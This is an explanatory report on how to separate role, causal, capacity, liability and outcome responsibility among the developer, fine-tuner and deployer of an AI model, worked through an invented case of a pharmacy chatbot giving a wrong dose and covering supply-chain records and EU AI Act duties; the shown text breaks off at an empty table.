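# Separating Role, Causal and Outcome Responsibility among the Developers, Fine-Tuners and Deployers of an AI Model

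## The parties to a model and the meanings of "responsible"

Often one company trains a general AI model, another adapts it for some purpose, and a third offers it to the public. If the product injures someone, it is hard to say who is responsible, partly because there are three candidates and partly because "responsible" has several meanings, including having a duty to do something and having to answer for what happened. Philosophers of law distinguished most of these meanings in the 1960s, and their distinctions apply to AI with fairly little adjustment.

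### Training, fine-tuning and deploying

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the weights. The program predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage from an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to what actually came next. After trillions of such fragments, the model can write, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. The company that does this initial training is the *developer*. It usually then trains the model to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Training a model from scratch costs so much that few companies do it; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among them. Some developers let customers use a model only through the developer's own servers. Others publish the weights for anyone to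 download, and then have little control over how people use them.

A *fine-tuner* takes the developer's finished weights and trains them further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a narrower purpose, such as several thousand exchanges between nurses and patients. Some methods adjust all the weights, while others keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. Either way, the model's behaviour changes, sometimes in ways the fine-tuner did not intend. A model fine-tuned to answer medical questions briskly may lose some of the caution that the developer trained into it.

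The *deployer* puts a model to use in a product or service and decides how people interact with it. It writes the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, chooses filters that block certain answers, connects tools such as a database of medicines, and decides whether a human reads an answer before the customer does. A bank or a shop can do all this without employing anyone who could train a model. These choices don't change the model's weights, but they can determine whether a mistake reaches anyone.

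Each party contributes a *layer* of the finished system: the base model, the fine-tuning or the deployment. The parties are named for the work they do, so one firm can be more than one party. OpenAI is both developer and deployer because it trains models and also runs ChatGPT. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model for use in its own wards is both fine-tuner and deployer.

The rest of this report uses one invented case. A developer trains a general model, and a fine-tuner adapts it to medical chat. A pharmacy chain runs the adapted model as an advice service for its customers, with no pharmacist checking the answers. A customer asks the service about a medicine, is told the wrong dose, takes it, and suffers a loss of $1,000,000. At first, nobody knows whether the error came from the base model, the fine-tuner's examples, the chain's instructions, or some combination of these. All three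 companies could truthfully say they were "not responsible" in one sense of the word, even if one or more of them was responsible in another.

### Hart's sea captain

Discussions of responsibility usually start with the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished four senses of "responsible" in a 1967 article, reprinted the following year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, recounts that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg catalogued ten or eleven senses at about the same time. Gardner prefers Hart's shorter list because he thinks many of Feinberg's distinctions are nuances of English idiom, and he complains that later writers still switch between senses to suit their arguments.

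Hart introduced the four senses with a story about a ship's captain. Karin Boxer reprints and annotates it in a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by Pulman. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. On his last voyage he was drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship and all its passengers. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. The captain always insisted that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the lives and property lost. Hart adds that, since the captain is still living, he is morally responsible for the deaths too.

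Before the ship left port, the captain had *role responsibility*, meaning the tasks and duties that attach to a position, whatever happens afterwards. Hart defined roles broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, that agreement is enough to give each of them a role responsibility. But nobody would call a soldier's duty to pick up a piece of litter when ordered one of his "responsibilities", and Hart's best guess was that the word applies to duties that need care over some length of time. Boxer doubts that using it for all duties would do much harm. It matters more that duties differ in how much they demand. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that a captain must get the ship and the people on it safely to their destination, not merely try to. A pharmacy chain's duty about doses could likewise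 be to take care that they are right or to ensure that they are right, and a chain that took every care and still gave out a wrong dose would have met the weaker duty but failed the stronger.

The drunkenness and the storms are rival candidates for *causal responsibility*, which means having been a cause of the harm. Weather can have it as well as people, and it implies neither blame nor a duty to pay. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives the example of a driver who has a heart attack and fails to halt at a stop sign, causing an accident for which she may be blameless. Of Hart's senses, this is the only one in which the model itself can be responsible for the customer's injury. Hart also noted that when people say a living person *was* responsible for an outcome, they normally mean that she caused it, whereas when they say she *is* responsible, they mean that she has to answer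 for it.

The doctors were judging *capacity responsibility*, the mental abilities a person needs to be answerable at all: understanding, reasoning, and control over their own conduct. Companies have no psychology of this kind, so the idea has to be extended to cover what an organisation knew or could have found out, what it could control, and what means it had. Hart did not make this extension himself, but without some such extension we could not ask whether a developer could have foreseen the wrong dose.

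The courts were concerned with *liability responsibility*, which means being open to a sanction or a duty to compensate. Hart divided it into legal and moral forms, and the captain bore both. Hart's collaborator Tony Honoré provided a fifth sense, *outcome responsibility*, in which an outcome counts as a person's own because their action produced it, whether or not they were at fault. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré (1998) gives the example of someone who unavoidably trips another person and, though not to blame, still owes them an apology and a hand up.

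Hart's list does not include fault, meaning a failure to show the care or conduct one owed, because fault combines several of the senses he lists. On Johnson's account, a person is blameworthy if she had the capacity to understand and control what she did, did something she ought not to have done (such as neglecting a role responsibility), and thereby caused the harm. That judgement draws on Hart's capacity, role and causal senses of responsibility. A company can therefore admit to one of these without admitting fault, and denying one may fully answer a charge of fault while leaving the company answerable in some other way.

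### Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), who work in computer science, law and philosophy at the University of York, turn these distinctions into a template that an investigator can fill in. They start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An investigator must specify the actor, the sense of "responsible" and the occurrence before the sentence has a definite meaning.

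The actor may be an AI system, an individual human or an institution. Porter and colleagues offer four readings of "is responsible for": causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An occurrence is morally *attributable* to an actor who was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. The actor is morally *accountable*, and so deserves resentment or blame, if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people may generally expect. Porter and colleagues leave out Hart's capacity sense because they assume that the humans involved have the relevant capacities. AI systems can be causes and can have tasks, but on this framework they have no duties or liability, because no legal system treats them as persons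 and they cannot choose to act differently. An inquiry into the pharmacy case therefore cannot end with the finding that the model made an error.

People tend not to specify the occurrence that someone is responsible for, and this causes a good deal of confusion. Porter and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of occurrence: the decisions, actions and omissions of an AI system, the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions, and the consequences of any of these. The pharmacy case involves at least three occurrences: the chain's decision to run the service without a pharmacist's check, the wrong dose given by a model that the chain did not train, and the customer's injury. If the fine-tuner says that the chain is responsible and the chain says that the fine-tuner is, they may not be disagreeing, because one is talking about the missing check and the other about the dose.

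The framework also has a set of dependencies between the senses. Porter and colleagues state them as necessary conditions:

| Sense of responsibility | Necessary condition of |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Legal liability; moral attributability |
| Role responsibility, as a legal duty | Legal liability |
| Role responsibility, as a moral duty or expected moral standard | Moral accountability |

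Accountability presupposes attributability, so causing the occurrence is indirectly a condition of accountability as well.

Failing a necessary condition for responsibility can rule a party out, but meeting it is not enough to make the party responsible. In negligence, the branch of law that Porter and colleagues take as their main case, the claimant must show not only that the defendant owed a duty of care, but also that the defendant broke it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered.

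A party can neglect a duty without causing the harm that follows. Johnson describes a night guard at a bank who forgets to check that a door is locked and so lets a burglar in. If the burglar had come through the roof instead, the guard would have neglected the same duty, but the neglect would have made no difference to the theft. In the pharmacy case, suppose that the fine-tuner had promised to test the model's answers about children's doses and never did, but the injured customer was an adult asking about an adult's medicine. The chain may have a grievance about the broken promise, but the missing tests did not contribute to this injury unless they would have exposed the same error.

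An actor can also be a cause without being at fault. The developer may have trained its model with all reasonable care and warned every customer not to use it for doses without supervision. If the wrong dose nonetheless came from something in the base model, the developer's work was a cause of the injury. For Porter and colleagues, an actor is causally responsible if it was *a* cause, even if it was not the main one.

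Mistakes in both directions have had effects outside philosophy. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. They think this worry is overdone, because investigators can trace causes freely and learn from them if they remember that causation is only a necessary condition for blame. The opposite mistake is to put the blame on someone simply because they had a duty. People tend to stop looking once they have found such a person, and the last human in the chain is the easiest to find. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to take over when the automation failed, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been negligent, but she was the only one held criminally liable. Investigators had documented engineering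 failures at length, yet prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit.

The table is slightly too strong as a statement about law in general. Honoré points out that an employer can be legally liable for an employee's act, which the employer did not do and need not have caused. Under *strict liability*, which is legal liability for harm without proof of fault, a claimant can win without showing that anyone broke a duty of care. Porter and colleagues mention both kinds of rule but leave them out of their diagrams. It seems fairest to read their conditions as sound for negligence and moral blame, and to check the particular rule whenever the law makes one party pay for another's act or pay without fault. They add that having had the relevant role is a condition of moral accountability only where someone assigned the roles sensibly. If no one at any of the three companies had the job of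 checking doses, that gap does not clear all three, since a company can fall short of ordinary care for others without breaching a written duty.

### Two meanings of "outcome responsibility"

The literature also uses "outcome responsibility" in a different sense, which comes from the philosopher Nicole Vincent, and the difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011) separates six concepts: Hart's four, outcome responsibility, and virtue responsibility, which is what people mean when they praise someone as a responsible person. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) summarises how the six fit together. Capacity shapes what roles people can have and what they can count as having caused. Role and cause together yield outcome responsibility, which, along with the person's virtue, guides what liability it is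 fair to impose. On this scheme, causing an outcome is never enough to make someone responsible for it. Every outcome has many causes, and the duties of a role supply the reason for singling one out.

Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, ties outcome responsibility closely to blame. The paper compares two children: Jane, who is eight and conscientious, and her brother John, who is seventeen and skips school. Because John is capable of more, his parents may expect more of him and therefore blame him for more. What each child can be blamed for is that child's outcome responsibility. Vincent calls the phrase a term of art, borrowed from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, and notes that others have called much the same thing "retrospective" or "historical" responsibility. Confusingly, one writer calls a component of it "causal responsibility". People who adopt the taxonomy differ in how closely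 they tie outcome responsibility to blame. The psychologists Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, treat it as a step that comes before praise or blame. Franklin's review of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts the whole volume under Vincent's six headings, explains it as being blameworthy for one's actions or their outcomes.

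The careful developer's model still produced the wrong dose. In Honoré's usage, calling that developer outcome-responsible means that the injury is partly its doing, so it may owe something, but doesn't imply that it did wrong. In Vincent's usage, the same statement is close to an accusation. A company's lawyers would be right to resist it in Vincent's sense but might have no good reason to resist it in Honoré's. Either usage is acceptable, but mixing them is an error. From here on, "outcome responsibility" always has the no-fault meaning, and "fault" or "blame" is used where fault or blame is at issue.

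### The order of the questions

Porter and colleagues suggest that tracing the causes can be a good first step towards settling liability and moral responsibility. There is a case for looking at duties before causes. The duties existed before the customer asked about the medicine, and an investigator who already knows how the injury came about will be tempted to discover a duty to prevent exactly that. Fault comes after causation, because carelessness that contributed nothing to the wrong dose has no bearing on this loss. Payment comes last. It draws on all the other answers, and also on legal rules that may depart from them. For the pharmacy, the questions run as follows:

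1. Who supplied what to whom, and what exactly went wrong?
2. What were the developer, the fine-tuner and the chain each supposed to do, before anyone asked the service about a dose?
3. Which of them contributed to the injury, through which layer, and by how much?
4. What could each of them have known and controlled, and did any of them fall short of the care it owed?
5. If a party was not at fault, does the injury still count as its own, and if several were not at fault, whose is it?
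6. Who pays the $1,000,000, and in what shares?

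## Setting out the supply chain and the failure

Working out who supplied what to whom, and what went wrong, takes a list of the parties and a list of the events. Most of the work is clerical, but it is worth finishing before anyone argues about duties, because nobody will ask about the duties of a company missing from the list.

### What to record about each party

An investigator can build the list of parties in four steps:

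1. Name every organisation that worked on the system or supplied part of it, and note what it did.
2. Write down the decisions each one made, including decisions to leave something out.
3. Write down what each one handed on: weights, access to a server, test results, warnings, restrictions on use.
4. Establish who could still have changed or withdrawn the system on the day of the harm.

In the pharmacy case, the developer decided what text to train on and how cautious to make the model about medicines. The fine-tuner picked the medical conversations and decided when the result was good enough to sell. The pharmacy chain wrote the instructions, chose the filters and decided to do without a pharmacist. The last step takes more care because a model, unlike ordinary goods, often stays with the developer after the fine-tuner acquires it.

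The investigator also needs a record of the system as it was that day. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, notes that developers change weights and safety measures after release, while deployers change the instructions and the documents that the model draws on. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites research suggesting that the most important safeguard is a time-stamped copy of the system from the moment of the harm, like those that makers of self-driving vehicles already keep. For the pharmacy, that would mean keeping the version of the base model, the fine-tuned weights, the chain's instructions and filter settings, any medicines database, and the conversation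 itself. Probably no single company holds all of these.

### Who keeps control after supplying a model

Brown describes seven configurations of supplier and customer, taken from the Centre for European Policy Studies. They range from a firm that builds everything with its own staff and data to a developer that sells only code, which the customer uses to train its own model. Four arrangements cover most products built on a general model.

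The most common arrangement is probably for the deployer to access the model through the developer's servers. The deployer's software sends each customer's question to the developer's machines, which send back an answer. As Brown notes, the developer can watch how deployers use the model and block uses it has prohibited, and only the developer can alter the model. A deployer that notices a wrong dose can rewrite its own instructions to the model, add a filter or shut down its service, but it can't correct the model.

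In hosted fine-tuning, the fine-tuner uploads its examples, the developer's machines do the training, and the adapted model stays on the developer's servers, so the fine-tuner never has a copy. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict new self-serve fine-tuning from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base model, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. OpenAI chooses when to retire a model and gives notice beforehand.

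A developer that publishes its model's weights does not see what users ask the model or how it answers, and cannot recall copies of the weights. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though Brown thinks it is unclear how much misuse such licences prevent. Whether the developer remains responsible after publication is a separate question from whether it keeps control.

Finally, one firm may train, adapt and deploy the model itself, in which case it has all the control and all the records.

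| Arrangement | Who could change the model | Who could withdraw the model | Who could record questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer and deployer |
| Fine-tuning hosted by the developer | Developer; fine-tuner, by ordering new training | Developer; fine-tuner, for its own version | Developer and deployer; fine-tuner, if the traffic passes through it |
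| Openly released weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, and the deployer |
| One firm doing everything | That firm | That firm | That firm |

In all four, the deployer could at least have stopped offering its own service. The last column lists who *could* keep records, but whether they did depends on contracts, privacy rules and how soon a company deletes its logs, so an investigator should ask for the records early.

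Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) write in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that companies at the top of the supply chain keep the ability to control the systems they release. This is true of hosted models but hardly of downloaded ones. Suppose a researcher had told the developer about the dosing error a week before the customer asked her question. The developer could have corrected the fine-tuner's model or switched it off if it was on the developer's servers. If the fine-tuner had downloaded the weights, the developer could only have published a warning and a better version, and hoped that the fine-tuner noticed.

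### How these chains differ from ordinary manufacturing

When a carmaker buys brakes, it receives physical parts that the supplier cannot alter after delivery and that an engineer can remove and examine after a crash. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an industry that works differently in four respects.

First, the companies depend on one another continuously, because data passes between their systems every time someone uses the product. They need not have agreed to work together, or even know of each other. A fault in one system spreads to the rest. If a facial recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, so will every application that relies on it, and the firms that built those applications may find out only when something odd happens.

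The chains also change, sometimes from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system that detects a face and sends a request to a second company's service to identify the person, which may trigger a third company's service to raise an alert. When no face appears, the second and third companies take no part. The investigator needs to know which systems handled this customer's question, so the engineers' diagram of the pharmacy service may be the wrong document to start from.

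Third, the largest providers operate at many stages, owning data centres, models and consumer products. They may also use their customers' data to improve their models, which makes those customers suppliers too. If the developer had trained its model partly on questions that pharmacies sent it, the pharmacy chain would appear on the list twice, as a customer and as a supplier of data.

The fourth feature is consolidation around a few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers depend on each of these providers more than it depends on any one of them, so it can offer standard contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. These contracts typically reserve the provider's right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim liability for what happens through its use. An investigator can use the clause reserving that right as good evidence that the provider still had control on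 the day of the harm.

AI supply chains share some of these features with other technology industries. Brown lists several, including heavy use of other people's software. Brown also recalls a 2021 Brazilian police investigation into gold mined illegally on Kayapó indigenous land, which may have ended up in phones and games consoles despite the buyers' codes of conduct. Manufacturers lost track of distant suppliers long before language models existed. The supplier's ability to keep changing a component after selling it seems newer. A downloaded model is more like the brake, because it stays the same until whoever holds it changes it.

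Even with a downloaded model, however, it is hard to trace a behaviour to one supplier. Wang and colleagues argue that once someone has fine-tuned a model or built it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original components and say which supplier was responsible for which behaviour. This may be too pessimistic where the original base model is still available, since an investigator can put the same question to both versions, which is another reason to keep copies.

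### Finding the parties and knowing where to stop

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but little beyond that. The pharmacy chain may know the fine-tuner but not which base model the fine-tuner used. Asking every party for its immediate suppliers and customers, then combining the replies, is a practical way to reconstruct the chain.

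Information about risks gets lost in the same way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the business using a system may not know its dangers: a supplier kept them confidential, the supplier did not know either, or the danger arose only when several companies' work was combined. Suppose the fine-tuner had trained the model to answer briefly, and the chain had instructed it not to send customers to a doctor. Each choice might have passed its own company's tests, and neither company would have recorded the combination as a hazard.

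Recent accounts also name parties other than the developer, fine-tuner and deployer. Wang and colleagues add *integrators*, who build a model into an application and so shape how people use it. Chaturvedi and colleagues include both integrators and *overseers*, meaning internal reviewers and outside regulators. A software contractor that wrote the pharmacy's instructions and connected its medicines database would be an integrator. Its work belongs to the deployment layer, but it should be listed separately because the chain may never have read what the contractor wrote. A clinical safety committee at the chain would be an overseer, and its approval of the service, if it gave it, would count as a decision even though the committee built nothing.

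Chaturvedi and colleagues also set out the records each party can produce, which an investigator can then request. The developer should have evaluation reports and a *model card*, a short document describing the model. The fine-tuner should have training records, and the application's builder should have its logs and its reasons for the design. The deploying organisation should be able to say who had which job, and any professional who reviewed answers should have recorded the review.

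Authors use the same words for different parties, and statutes have their own definitions. In Reed and colleagues' scheme, the "deployer" adapts the model for a particular use, the "user" is the business that puts it to work, and the "recipient" is the person on the receiving end. The fine-tuner is therefore a deployer and the pharmacy chain is a user. It is safer to describe what each company did before adding the label.

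In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 companies that provide models and searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 connected organisations, even though public documents leave out private deals. These organisations form a network in which the same firm is often a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another.

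An inquiry into one wrong dose does not need to include chipmakers and investors. Cobbe and colleagues suggest narrowing the list by separating the parts of a supply chain that determine its outcome from those that could be replaced without affecting it. This test would normally exclude the company that rented out the computers, since another company's computers would have produced much the same answer. That company is still worth contacting, because it may hold logs that the others have deleted.

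### Stating what happened

Porter and colleagues list seven kinds of occurrence and star the three that AI systems produce, to distinguish them from human conduct. A *decision\** is an output such as a prediction, a classification or a piece of text. An *action\** is a physical manoeuvre, such as a driverless car changing lane. An *omission\** is a failure to produce an output. When human conduct is at issue and nobody yet knows which individuals in a company were involved, Porter and colleagues recommend starting with the company.

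The pharmacy service has no physical parts, so none of its outputs is an action\*. The other six kinds all apply to the case. The right-hand column below lists the parties whose work an investigator should examine, but being listed is not a finding against anyone.

| Occurrence | Kind | Whose work or conduct to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The service stated the wrong dose | Decision\* | Developer, fine-tuner and chain, since any layer may have shaped the answer |
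| An automatic filter, if there was one, failed to flag the answer | Omission\* | The chain and whoever supplied the filter |
| The fine-tuner trained the model on conversations it had selected | Action | Fine-tuner |
| The chain chose to run the service without a pharmacist | Decision | Chain |
| No one checked the answer before the customer read it | Omission | The chain and anyone else who had agreed to check |
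| The customer took the dose | Action | Customer |
| The customer suffered an injury and lost $1,000,000 | Consequence | Everyone above, once the causes are known |

The answer can differ from row to row. Nobody checked the service's correct answers either, so the omission may have happened thousands of times before it mattered. The chain could be responsible for all those omissions, but its responsibility for the injury depends on whether a check would have caught this error. The claim for $1,000,000 concerns only the last row. Porter and colleagues confine legal liability to consequences because a claim needs an actual harm. The other rows explain how that harm came about.

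It helps to quote the question and the answer in full, and to note the dose a pharmacist would have given, because "the service gave bad advice" could describe several failures. If the customer had mistyped the name of her medicine, and the service gave the right dose for the medicine she typed, then the failure, if there was one, was that the service did not ask her to confirm the name. The investigator would then be looking for a different cause.

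### Two mistakes in drawing up the lists

An incident report can easily treat "the AI" as the last actor in the chain. The signs are mostly grammatical. The system "decided", "misunderstood" or "hallucinated", no company is the subject of a verb, and the writer recommends improving the model without saying who should do it. Sometimes the writer also says that a company had transferred responsibility to the system. Porter and colleagues reject this because a system that can have no duties cannot receive any, and they warn that companies may use a system's complexity and independence to avoid responsibility. The writer can correct the fault by listing, beside every starred occurrence, the companies whose layers could have produced it, as in the first row of the table.

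An investigator who avoids this can still go too far and end the inquiry at the nearest employee, as prosecutors did after the Uber crash. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same framework to a system for predicting complications of diabetes, calls an operator who takes the blame in this way a "liability sink".

The other mistake is to copy the parties from the contracts, which lists each company once, under one title, even if it did several jobs. Cobbe and colleagues draw a typical chain in which a single provider rents computing infrastructure to one AI company, supplies an AI service to another, and hosts the finished application. Companies can also choose titles that suit their interests. European data protection law places most obligations on the "controller" of personal data and few on a "processor" that acts on the controller's instructions, so AI providers tend to describe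 themselves in their contracts as processors, even when they use customers' data for their own purposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union has consistently held that the facts take precedence over the contract, but establishing those facts takes a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation.

A decision without an owner is a sign of this mistake. Someone chose the conversations the fine-tuner trained the model on, and if the fine-tuner's staff all say they did not, the list is wrong. Perhaps the chain picked conversations from its own archive of customer enquiries and sent them to the fine-tuner. The chain would still be the fine-tuner's customer under the contract, but it would have done part of the fine-tuning, so it would need a second entry on the list for that work.

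## Role responsibility: what each party was supposed to do

To avoid judging in hindsight, an investigator should list each party's duties from laws, contracts and guidance written before the customer asked the question. Some duties are easy to find this way, but others turn out to be missing or to bind a different company from the one everyone assumed.

### Where to look for duties

Porter and colleagues divide role responsibilities into tasks, legal duties and moral duties. A task is a job that goes with a position, such as updating the medicines database every Monday. A legal duty may require reasonable care, or compliance whatever the effort and cost. The basic moral duties are to avoid harming people without justification and, in some circumstances, to help them. Porter and colleagues concede that it can be unclear how far these moral duties extend with AI systems.

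Many of the tasks are in contracts and in the usage policies that developers attach to their models. With very few exceptions, companies owe contractual duties only to each other. Suppose that the developer's usage policy required a qualified person to review medical advice before a customer saw it, and that the chain had accepted this policy. The chain broke its promise to the developer by running the service without a pharmacist, but the customer normally can't sue on that promise. She could still use the clause to prove that the chain knew about the precaution and had agreed to it.

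Professional standards matter even where no law makes them compulsory. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues explain that courts hearing negligence claims may use industry standards and expert evidence to decide how far a duty extended and whether someone departed from it, so published guidance can decide a case. But despite more than 400 standards to choose from, engineers have little settled agreement on how to develop machine learning safely. Ryan and colleagues were writing about purpose-built systems such as driverless cars, and agreement on general models is unlikely to be any greater. Pharmacy is an old profession with settled rules about advice on doses, so it will probably be much easier to establish what the chain's profession expected of it than what the fine-tuner's did.

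| Source of duties | What to collect | What it might require in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and case law | Statutes in force on the day, regulators' guidance | Developer: documentation of the model. Chain: reasonable care for its customers |
| Contracts and usage policies | Every agreement between neighbouring companies, in the version then in force | Fine-tuner: tests of answers about doses. Chain: human review of medical advice |
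| Professional standards | Pharmacy rules, engineering standards, published good practice | Chain: a pharmacist's involvement in advice on doses |
| Morality | Evidence of what each company knew and could easily have done | All three: not exposing customers to a danger they know of and could cheaply remove |

A company may also have a *RACI matrix*, a project management chart showing who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, and who should be consulted or informed. An investigator should ask for it but expect it to be of limited use. Ryan and colleagues think these charts are adequate for assigning large tasks, such as preparing a safety report, but not for dealing with a complex supply chain or establishing legal liability.

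### Four criteria for a well-assigned role

A duty set out on paper may not be a sensible one to impose. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, appropriate to its context, achievable in practice, and compatible with the party's other tasks and duties. They call these criteria rather than conditions because a company can still have a role responsibility that doesn't meet them.

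The pharmacy chain's contract might require the fine-tuner to make answers "clinically suitable". That wording fails the first criterion because the fine-tuner could read it as a ban on rude or alarming replies, while the chain's lawyers could read it as covering doses. A clear version would name a reference book and require the model's answer to match the dose printed there for the customer's age and weight.

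A role fits its context when the effort it demands is proportionate to the need, with most of the work going into reducing the most harmful risks. If a fine-tuner had to test 5,000 answers for friendliness and only fifty for dosage, its role would be clear but would fit badly, because dosage errors are more harmful. A role that made the developer of a general model check the brand names of medicines in every country would fit just as badly.

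Human checks tend to fail the requirement that a duty be achievable. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over a self-driving vehicle instantaneously. Suppose the chain had appointed one pharmacist to check the service's answers, and the service handled 4,000 conversations a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take 133 hours. In an eight-hour shift the pharmacist could read 240, or 6 percent, so she would most likely have missed the wrong dose. She would formally have failed in her duty, but the fault would lie with whoever designed the job.

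The last criterion concerns conflicts. An engineer should not have to deliver a product on time if doing so means neglecting a duty to make it acceptably safe. At the chain, a conflict could arise if the manager who decides when the service refers customers to a pharmacist also earns a bonus for every conversation that ends without a referral.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, tries to specify in detail, and in advance, the duties of each party in an AI supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act's three main roles. A *model provider* supplies a general-purpose model. An *AI system provider* supplies an application, usually one with a narrower, specific purpose. A *deployer*, in the Act's sense, is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

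These labels do not match the ones used so far. The developer in the pharmacy case is clearly a model provider. The chain had an application built and runs it under its own name, so it is probably a system provider as well as a deployer. The fine-tuner could be a model provider, a system provider or only a supplier, depending on what it changed and what it sold.

Model providers' duties are mostly to provide information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heavier duties, which include testing for serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft.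 The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations. A developer that publishes its weights under a genuinely free licence can be exempt from the duty to document the model for others, unless the model has systemic risk. None of these duties requires the developer to make sure that its model gives the right dose.

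For applications, almost all duties depend on whether the system is "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks continuously, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions for use, and have the system assessed before selling it. Deployers must follow the instructions, keep logs and assign human oversight to competent people. The oversight duty comes closest to requiring the pharmacist who was missing.

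A system can be high-risk because its use falls within one of eight listed areas, or because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and scoring credit among its examples. Answering customers' questions about medicines does not obviously fit any of the listed areas. If the pharmacy service is high-risk at all, it is more likely because software that recommends doses can count as a medical device.

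### Becoming a provider by changing a system

Some companies take on a provider's duties without having built the original system. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
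- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A company can change a system's purpose without training it. Suppose the fine-tuner had sold a finished chatbot for general health questions. If the chain had then rewritten the chatbot's instructions to turn it into a dosing tool that qualified as high-risk, that edit alone would have made the chain its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), concludes that companies need to work out beforehand which changes will have this effect. This is hardest for general-purpose systems, because it is not easy to say what their intended purpose was.

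The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. In 2026 lawmakers stated that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, a provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one.

That exit from cooperation looks too generous, because a company that knew its chatbot confused two medicines could keep this to itself by forbidding high-risk use in its terms. It is not yet clear how much wording the authorities will require. On the related question of whether a general-purpose system is high-risk, Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give little weight to a bare disclaimer. Under the draft, the provider has to exclude high-risk uses throughout its instructions,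 contracts and terms, and a disclaimer will not help if those materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Reading the exit just as strictly would prevent the worst abuse of it.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing what information, access and help the suppliers will give. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, finds that the Act leaves the contents of these agreements almost entirely open. Companies can therefore adapt them to each case, but suppliers who fear excessive demands may refuse to serve high-risk customers, including those in medicine. Some of the contracts that the rule depends on also do not exist in practice. A company that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company, and perhaps none with the model's developer.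 The operator of an online medicines database that the pharmacy service consults may not know that it is supplying an AI system. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, the developer of a freely downloadable model might need a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses it, which seems unworkable.

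### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the duties that would matter to the pharmacy's customer do not apply yet, because an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives its publication date as 24 July. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were to follow. They had published only one by October.

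| Duty | Who bears it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
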